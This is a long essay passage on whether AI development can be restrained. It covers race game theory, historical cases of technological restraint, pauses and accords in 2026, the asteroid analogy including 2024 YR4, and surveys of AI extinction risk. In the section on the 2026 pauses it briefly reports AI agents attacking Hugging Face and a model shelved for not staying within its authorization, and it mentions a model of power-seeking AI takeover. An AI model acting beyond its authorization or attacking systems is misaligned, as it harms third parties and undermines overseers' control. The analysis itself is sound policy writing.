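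Verification can help even when the fear is weak. In the first game, each developer could promise to hold back unless it catches the other racing. If it catches a cheat early enough, both race on equal terms and the cheat gets −5 instead of 7.8. Cheating is then worse on average than holding back if the chance of catching it that early is above about 61%, so inspections can work even if they miss some cheating.

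Aguirre thinks such inspections are feasible because advanced AI needs specialized chips that only a handful of companies make. He proposes that governments require developers to report how much computing power they use, and that they set hard caps on the amount used for training and running AI systems. Security features built into the chips could help enforce the caps.

### When competition leaves no choice

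The game covers a single decision by two developers, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe has a theory about the combined effect of such decisions over decades. Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, and in 2015 Dafoe tried to find out how much of it was true. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarizes his argument, economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while.

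His mechanism resembles natural selection. A country that adopts an effective weapon or a more productive machine can conquer or outgrow countries that don't, so others copy it to avoid that fate. Eventually, most of the surviving countries have the technology. A historian might think the technology had its own momentum, although people chose it at every step.

Japan was free to do without modern guns, but only until it faced a rival who had them. Its Tokugawa rulers restricted guns for about two centuries while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a bleaker claim by MacInnes and colleagues (2024), that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

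Dafoe's theory is more useful than the claim that nobody can stop progress because it specifies conditions. It applies only when a technology gives its owners a large advantage, they can use it before others catch up, and competition continues. A treaty that both sides can verify removes some of the pressure to build, as in the game.

Superintelligence might not give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets out what such an advantage would require. The technology would have to increase military power extremely quickly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. It would also have to overcome existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. And a rival that saw the leap coming might use force or threats to stop the project before it succeeded. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution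 did, the leading country might gain no decisive advantage.

In the game, this would shrink the prize. If winning were worth 1 point instead of 10, and losing were worth -1, a risk of just 1% would remove the temptation to race alone. But governments act on what they believe the prize to be, so a race for a decisive advantage would be just as dangerous if that advantage didn't exist.

### What people have held back from, and what they haven't

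People have held back from some technologies and gone ahead with others. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and many people expected a cloned human to follow soon. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person, although researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2018.

Restraint on germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children can pass on, has been less complete. Most scientists agreed that it was too early to try it in a pregnancy. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway, and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the practice didn't spread. That is a reasonable success for a medical norm. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single group with a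 superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every violation.

Many states have chosen not to build nuclear weapons despite having a great deal to gain from them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. *On Inevitability* points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted the bomb, and that it was easier then to argue that nuclear weapons would spread everywhere than it is now to argue that superintelligence is coming. Countries held back partly because the United States promised to protect its allies and because inspectors could monitor nuclear material. Still, this restraint only limited the spread of a weapon that several countries had already built and have kept.

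The people who built that weapon began because they feared Germany would build one. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes what came next as positive feedback, in which the project's success led governments and businesses to spend heavily on other science with military potential.

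The hydrogen bomb was closer to a deliberate test of restraint. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. They argued that the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance, without inspectors. President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950, largely because he expected the Soviet Union to build the weapon too. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first two-stage design in 1955.

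Nobody knows whether the pledge would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, Truman judged the Soviets correctly, but both countries still ended up in more danger than if neither had built the weapon.

In these cases, countries showed the most restraint when they had little to lose by it. No army, for example, wanted cloned soldiers who would take eighteen years to grow up. If governments see AGI as Aguirre thinks they do, it has more in common with the hydrogen bomb. But the people who most fear superintelligence think it would kill whoever builds it, and Truman didn't expect that of an American hydrogen bomb. Their view describes the second game, in which no one wants to race alone. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites a 2016 book on war and technology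 by the historian Alex Roland, who argues that even military technologies aren't inevitable and that people can resist the historical forces behind them.

### Technologies that nobody hears about

A few famous cases can't show how often restraint works, and the way people choose them can bias the answer in either direction. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues that averting dangerous machines by not building them deserves basic consideration and isn't hard to imagine in the real world. She was responding to colleagues who treated the idea as hopeless. As she saw it, they thought people could build something like a god, but that getting people to coordinate was too hard. She also pointed to valuable technologies, including some in medical research, that people have developed or adopted more slowly for the sake of safety.

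Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, looked at the history of technologies that states delayed or abandoned. He found more restraint than he expected, including cases where the technology had strategic promise and people at the time thought it was nearly inevitable. He also argues that historians probably undercount such cases, because unbuilt weapons leave fewer traces.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose governments seriously considered 100 powerful technologies, built 70 and gave up 30. If historians notice all of the 70 but only 6 of the 30, they will know of 76 cases and think governments gave up the technology in about 8% of them, when the true figure for all 100 is 30%.

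But anyone collecting examples of restraint can make the opposite mistake. Many abandoned projects failed, were too expensive, or had no customers. If this is true of 20 of the 30 abandoned technologies, those 20 aren't evidence of whether people can give up something that works. Without them, the rate of restraint is 10 in 80, or about 13%. Other cases of restraint may still fail. A ban that has lasted 25 years counts as a success today, but it may not last 100.

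Slow medical research also differs from AGI in what a rival gains. A country that delays a vaccine suffers more illness and loses profit, but it doesn't risk being conquered by a country that approves the vaccine sooner. Grace's examples are therefore good evidence that people don't always take valuable technologies as soon as they can, but weaker evidence that two hostile governments would both turn down a military advantage. The nuclear cases, though few, matter more for that question than the drug examples.

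### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Other critics think that calling AGI inevitable helps drive the race to build it. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that belief in AGI's inevitability rests more on a philosophy of history than on technical knowledge. They trace the belief back at least to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a law of accelerating progress and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, called the Singularity inevitable while conceding that nobody could yet predict the process that would produce it. Ten years later he added that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to be first.

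Fisher and Severini distinguish the claim that AGI will certainly transform society from the claim that it probably will. They consider the first very hard to defend, because it requires certainty about how history works, but accept that the second might be right. Sceptics can also make mistakes when they extrapolate from historical curves. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who expects growth to level off, once projected that internet use would stabilize at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

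Their most important point for Harris's argument is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Similarly, in the second version of the game, each developer races only because it expects the other to. Pointing this out to one developer doesn't solve its problem, because if it stops believing in the race while its rival still believes, it gets the worst payoff in the table.

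O'Sullivan calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability". He notes that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the middle of the last century. He thinks the moving date helps companies because it is close enough to justify enormous investment but far enough away to put off accountability. Investors then put in money, researchers join the companies, and governments hold off on regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also criticizes the "veneer of inevitability" created by saying that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks this claim gives governments an excuse to do nothing about AI already in use. It adds that warnings about extinction make this worse, because they present AI as all-powerful and encourage an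 arms race with China.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), observes that AI companies that stand to gain from AGI also call for safety rules that would make it harder for newcomers to compete. He adds that defence contractors and the officials who buy from them benefit from talk of a Chinese victory. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero.

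These motives are a good reason to discount what the companies say about how close AGI is, but they don't show that the companies are wrong. And some of the people who insist most strongly that the race is real, including Aguirre, want to end it.

The critics also overstate what prophecy can do. Belief can produce money, talent and a race, but it can't make AGI technically possible. *The AGI Mythology* itself gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious AI programme of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field, and it failed even by its own standards. If today's methods can't reach human ability, the present race will fail too.

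### How many people would have to agree

Borretti makes a more practical objection to inevitability. Almost anything will happen on a long enough timescale, so he proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years. He questions whether superintelligence is inevitable within ten years, because so few people can build it. He counts in effect two leading companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly and hire from the same small pool of experts. He adds that only the United States and China are in the race.

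His count of companies is probably too low. Aguirre lists DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies founded specifically to develop AGI, and says Meta, Microsoft and others are now on much the same path. But the number of developers matters. If each has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, independently of the others, there is an 81% chance that two developers will both keep to it, but only a 35% chance that ten all will.

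Borretti also responds to the claim that no one could refuse something so profitable. He argues that humans would lose control of a superintelligent economy and so wouldn't get the profits. He adds that rich countries regularly give up valuable technologies out of caution, and says that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere". That is an exaggeration, since China is building reactors quickly while several Western countries have closed theirs. One would expect this uneven result when countries act on caution individually, without an agreement between them.

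The strongest reply to Borretti is that the field won't stay small. The most advanced systems are expensive, but the cost of matching an older system tends to fall as chips and training methods improve. Suppose AGI cost $10 billion to build today and the cost halved every year. After ten years it would be about $10 million, within reach of thousands of companies and some criminals. A cap on computing power would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller machines. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because enriching uranium still takes a large industrial plant.

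This makes a permanent ban much harder than a delay. An agreement with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about an even chance of lasting 23 years, but only a 5% chance of lasting a century. Harris could accept every example of restraint above and still say that people will eventually build it.

Borretti replies that "eventually" doesn't justify doing it now. He compares the argument to saying that since you will die someday, you might as well die today. A delay of 23 years could be worth a lot if researchers used it to learn how to make AI safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant efforts to restrain AI's capabilities, but opposes abandoning technical safety work in favour of restraint alone. Safety researchers need the time that restraint provides, and a delay achieves little unless they use it.

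Some opponents of slowing down think a delay could increase the danger. If chips kept improving during a pause, developers might have far more computing power when it ended, and progress could jump suddenly. A pause that also limited the stock of advanced chips would reduce this problem, but it would require a much more demanding agreement than one that only covered training.

### The pauses of 2026

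In 2026 the leading companies showed that they could stop some of their work for a few weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training, this time of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authorization (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

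Competition didn't make these decisions impossible, but they were temporary, and each company could reverse its own. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. In February, Anthropic had abandoned a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This matches the first game, in which a company that expects its rivals to keep going does so too.

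Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to change what the companies expect of one another. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Evaluators could provide some of the verification needed in the game, but only at companies that let them in. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, even though he had delayed one of Meta's models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta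 Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

President Trump refused to slow the industry down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's report on the signing, *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that broke it to get ahead would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

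Four days earlier, the American government had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. In 1949, Fermi and Rabi could count on a hydrogen bomb test being detectable from another continent. A training run produces no such signal, and each government chooses what to report through the incident channel.

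## The comparison with an incoming asteroid

Governments are more likely to restrain AI development if they think it is already leading to disaster. Several writers have tried to persuade them that it is by comparing AI to an arrival from space, first of aliens and later of an asteroid. The comparison is a sound guide to when to start preparing, but much weaker evidence that there is anything to prepare for.

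### From aliens to asteroids

Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek compared the arrival of advanced AI to the arrival of aliens in a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They imagined a superior civilization sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades", and people answering, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought nobody would be so casual about aliens, but that the world was treating AI in more or less this way. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the danger.

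Harris repeated the story in his 2016 talk, credited it to Russell and specified when the aliens would arrive: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." He thought 50 years was not much time for such a large challenge. Because he expected people to build superintelligence anyway, he called for something like a Manhattan Project to make it safe and avoid an arms race.

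Russell switched to an asteroid comparison in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He was answering Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had compared worrying about AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied that a distant danger can still need immediate work if the work takes a long time. He thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

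The longest version is Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He asks readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and he expects that people would rush to deflect it. Half of AI researchers give AI the same odds, he says, but the response has been closer to the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which celebrity gossip and lobbying defeat a workable plan to save the Earth. He then sorts the objections he hears into types of "asteroid denial". These are some of them:

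| Tegmark's label | The objection | His reply |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no asteroid" | AGI is impossible | Intelligence is information processing, and silicon can do it as well as carbon |
| "It won't hit us for a long time" | AGI is decades away | Leading researchers have cut their estimates sharply |
| "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" | AI will stall at the human level | AI that can do AI research will improve itself |
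| "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" | Superintelligence would be harmless | Humans wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it |
| "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" | The benefits are too great to give up | They come only if the AI shares human goals |
| "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" | China would win the race | Nobody wins a race that ends in losing control |
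| "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | Nobody can stop it | Not trying guarantees failure |

Tegmark also has a label for people who think the subject distracts from other problems.

Calling all of these "denial" assumes that the danger is real. Someone who says that superintelligence would be harmless disagrees with Tegmark about whether it resembles an asteroid at all. Tegmark does answer this objection, but his answer relies on the comparison with rhinos, and the asteroid adds nothing to it.

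The aliens were a fairer comparison in that they might be friendly or hostile, and Hawking and his co-authors wrote that AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. An asteroid can only be bad, so by replacing the aliens with one, Russell and Tegmark made the case for preparing sound stronger without adding any evidence about AI.

### When to start preparing

Even so, Russell's point about timing still holds. When to start preparing depends on how long the danger will take to arrive and how long the preparation will take, so we can't dismiss the danger as "a long way off" without comparing the two.

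Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 years, and that learning to make it safe takes 20 years of work. If researchers start now, there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives before they finish. If they wait ten years, they will finish in year 30, and the chance rises to 60%. Each year of waiting adds two percentage points.

The answer changes with the assumptions, as these invented cases show:

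| Arrival | Preparation | Late if you start now | Late if you wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the next 50 years, equally likely | 20 years | 40% | 60% |
| Exactly 50 years from now | 20 years | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly 50 years from now | Anything up to 60 years, equally likely | 17% | 33% |
| Between 100 and 150 years from now | 20 years | 0% | 0% |
| Any of the next 50 years, equally likely | 20 years, but work in the first ten years is only a quarter as useful | 55% | 60% |

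Russell's asteroid is urgent because, as he says, nobody can tell in advance how much time the solution needs. If we knew that the asteroid would arrive in 2069 and that the work would take 20 years, we could safely put the work off for 30. With AI, both the date and the length of the work are uncertain, which strengthens his argument. Ng would still be right to wait if he were confident that AGI was more than a century away, but whether anyone can be that confident depends on the forecasts.

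The last row gives a better objection to starting early than Ng's. Engineers can work on deflecting an asteroid before they find one, because they know what asteroids are made of and how they move. Starting early also helps a great deal, because a push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it by at least 3,000 kilometres over ten years and three times as far over thirty. Safety researchers, by contrast, don't know what the first AGI will look like. Someone who set out in 1990 to make AI safe would probably have studied programs built from hand-written rules, and little of that work would apply to neural networks. If early work is mostly wasted, starting now still gains five points in the table, instead of twenty. Some preparation also doesn't depend much on how the AI works, such as building trust between governments or developing ways for them to inspect each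 other's computers.

The calculation leaves out the probability that AI will be dangerous. If an unprepared world has a 10% chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives, waiting ten years in the first case adds two percentage points to the overall risk. If the chance is 0.1%, waiting adds 0.02 points. Russell's argument is a reason to start before it's too late, but it isn't enough to determine how much to spend.

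### How AI differs from an asteroid

Astronomers announce a threatening asteroid after they have seen it, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Tegmark and Russell reply that many companies are openly trying to build it. Their effort doesn't guarantee success, whereas an asteroid already on a collision course can hit Earth without any further breakthroughs.

Gravity determines an asteroid's path, so astronomers can work out where it will be years from now. AI forecasters extend trends that depend on money, ideas and political decisions. Defenders of the comparison can answer that not knowing the date is a reason to start sooner, and the first row of the table supports them. But they also have to allow for the possibility that AGI will never arrive, which lowers the value of preparing.

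Nobody disputes the harm that an asteroid ten kilometres across would do, since its energy follows from its mass and speed, but people who agree that AGI is coming still disagree about whether it would kill everyone or no one. Russell puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who he says haven't explained why superintelligent AI would necessarily stay under human control. That is a fair demand of anyone who thinks there is no risk. Someone who thinks the risk is small needs only to show that control is likely, and the asteroid comparison doesn't help settle whether it is.

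People have good reasons to want more capable AI, whereas nobody wants an asteroid to arrive. Russell accepts this difference and argues that it supports his case. If AI had no benefits, nobody would be building it and there would be no danger. And if people fail to control the risks, there will be no benefits. His example is nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

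Russell's reply works well for safety research, which costs little and delays nothing, but it doesn't settle whether to delay AI itself. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and governments held it back for ten years. Ten million people would die whom AI would have saved. If you count only people alive today, as Gowers does, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.125 percentage points, because ten million is 0.125% of eight billion. A delay could easily do that if the chance of extinction is 10%, but not if it is 0.1%. The size of the probability therefore matters more for AI than for an asteroid, because stopping an asteroid doesn't mean giving up any benefits.

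The last difference is human choice. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objects that AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami, over which people have little control. If its makers are so worried, she suggests, maybe they should put the brakes on. Tegmark agrees about the brakes, and ends his essay by insisting that people still have time to slow down and change course. He thinks human control makes prevention easier, since people can avoid the danger by not building something, whereas stopping an asteroid takes a space mission. Harris, however, told his audience that there was "no brake to pull". If he's right, AI is more like an asteroid than Tegmark thinks, and people can only prepare for its arrival.

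Human choice also makes AI harder to stop than an asteroid in some ways. Companies can earn money by developing AI, and both sides in the race between developers want to get there first. No company would earn money by pulling an asteroid closer, and no country would race to be hit first, which is why Tegmark's joke about making the asteroid hit America first works.

Unlike a forecast about an asteroid's path, a forecast about AI can also change the outcome it predicts. It can intensify the race to build AI, as Fisher and Severini argue, or frighten developers into being careful.

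### A real asteroid: 2024 YR4

For a few weeks in early 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had an impact probability high enough to alarm people. A telescope in Chile spotted it on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon found that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). An asteroid of that size could badly damage the region it hit but couldn't threaten humanity. The agency estimates that one hits Earth every few thousand years on average.

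These are the published chances of an impact, from ESA for January and from NASA afterwards:

| Date | Earth | Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.2% | |
| Early February | 2.3% | |
| 18 February | 3.1% | |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| April | | 3.8% |
| June | | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | | Ruled out |

The 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). ESA's figure peaked at 2.8% the same day, just above the 2.7% briefly estimated for the much larger asteroid Apophis in 2004. Six days later, the estimated chance of impact had fallen to about one in 26,000.

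The probabilities changed during those weeks because astronomers learned more about where the asteroid would be, not because anything happened to it. After a few nights of observation, they could say only that it would be somewhere along a narrow strip of space in December 2032. In Smithsonian magazine's *Chance of asteroid strike in 2032 drops sharply after record-setting rise*, Richard Binzel, the planetary scientist who devised the scale for rating impact hazards, compares the strip to a fettuccine noodle. The strip overlapped Earth's position, and the probability of impact was the fraction of the strip that Earth covered.

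The odds rose at first because Earth took up a larger share of the strip as the strip shrank. Suppose the strip is a million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3% of the strip. If more observations cut the strip to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still within it, Earth covers 3.2%. If the strip then shrinks to 100,000 kilometres and Earth is outside it, the probability of impact drops to zero. On the day of the peak, ESA told readers that the rise was an expected result of better knowledge and might continue.

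If the 3.1% estimate was correct, further observations would bring the probability down to zero in about 97 of 100 such cases and up to 100% in the other three. The later fall was therefore the likely outcome, and it doesn't make the estimate a false alarm. For the same reason, a sceptic can't refute a 5% estimate of AI risk by pointing out that nothing has happened, and an estimate that has been rising won't necessarily keep rising.

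The estimates for the Moon changed in the same way, but more slowly. NASA raised its estimate of the chance of a lunar impact to 3.8% in April 2025, when infrared observations from the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the asteroid's estimated size to between 53 and 67 metres. Another Webb observation improved knowledge of the asteroid's future position by nearly 20%, and in June NASA put the chance at 4.3%. By then the asteroid was too faint for almost any telescope, and astronomers didn't expect to see it again until 2028.

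To look sooner, a team identified two narrow opportunities in February 2026 when Webb might detect the faint asteroid against stars whose positions were known very precisely, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* reports that the observations cut the uncertainty by a factor of more than 30. The asteroid should pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, with a margin of error of 800 kilometres, and clear the surface by more than 26 times that margin. NASA stressed that the asteroid's orbit hadn't changed and that only the precision of the prediction had improved.

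### Where the numbers for AI come from

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's chance of impact from its orbit. The best-known figures are personal judgements, often about different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei giving a 10–25% chance of something going very badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction.

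After Coxon's resignation, several researchers estimated the chance of extinction itself, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The estimates differ in their time limits and conditions, so they don't contradict one another and can't be averaged.

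The people who give interviews aren't a fair sample of researchers either. Irving's figure comes from interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of leading laboratories. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026).

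Katja Grace led broader surveys for AI Impacts, a research group, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 her team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, as described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Her team asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who received that wording. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

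AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, gives the details. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

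The median's doubling from 5% to 10% may reflect only a fairly small change of opinion, because people asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers. The mean rose by only about two points. Unlike the rise in 2024 YR4's odds, neither change came from measuring the risk itself.

A 10% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias. Worried researchers may be keener to answer. If those who give at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%. Grace's team checked for this kind of problem in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but the team couldn't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't. The bias could also run the other way. Researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to, so the 2024 survey probably underrepresents them. *Artificial General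 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

The results can depend heavily on who answers. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the average answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event aren't representative of AI researchers or the general public.

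### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 some respondents got a narrower version of the extinction question, which asked only about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine.

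Another question was about the long-run outcome if machines came to outperform humans at every task, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that it would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across the differently worded questions, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as serious as extinction. Tegmark drew on the 2022 survey when he wrote that half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction". That survey had 738 respondents, and AI Impacts says its questions were nearly identical to those of 2023, so they also covered outcomes other than extinction.

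The researchers' answers on dates are even less consistent. In the 2024 survey they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so it's hard to see what would take the extra 56 years. If a small change in wording can move a predicted date by half a century, it can presumably also move a 5% chance of extinction by a few points.

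Similar numbers can also describe very different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" included losses of more than $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) puts this finding beside a comment from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone "doesn't seem unreasonable", so a reader could easily take them for two estimates of the same danger.

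AI researchers can also seem less worried when asked a different question. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. This doesn't contradict Grace's surveys, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still expect things to go well.

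*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the human median of December 2024, but it adds little support. Language models learn from text that includes published estimates of AI risk, so they are probably repeating what people have written. Researchers also read one another's estimates, which makes their agreement less informative than it looks. By contrast, NASA and ESA both based their estimates of the impact risk from asteroid 2024 YR4, 3.1% and 2.8%, on measurements of its position.

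This undermines the opening of Tegmark's essay. He imagines half of all astronomers giving an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, which means the other half give it less. Astronomers with the same observations wouldn't split like that, because they would all do roughly the same calculation. If they did, people would suspect a mistake in the astronomy.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

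In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor turned doubts like these into a general argument in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a government should trust a probability only if the forecaster can justify it by induction or deduction. Insurers use induction when they price car insurance from past accidents, and astronomers use deduction when they calculate an orbit from a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can do neither for extinction by AI, so their probabilities are personal judgements that look more precise than they are.

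Induction fails because nobody can say which past events to count. The chance of extinction looks tiny if you count inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, but high if you count species that came up against humans, many of which are extinct. Russell mocks sceptics who argue that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. His own side has the same difficulty when it relies on chimpanzees or rhinos, because those animals didn't design the humans who threatened them. The human record also can't include a human extinction, because nobody would be here to read it.

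In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried a more deductive approach. He split the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps, from advanced AI becoming feasible by 2070 to a takeover amounting to an existential catastrophe. He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied them to get an overall probability of about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

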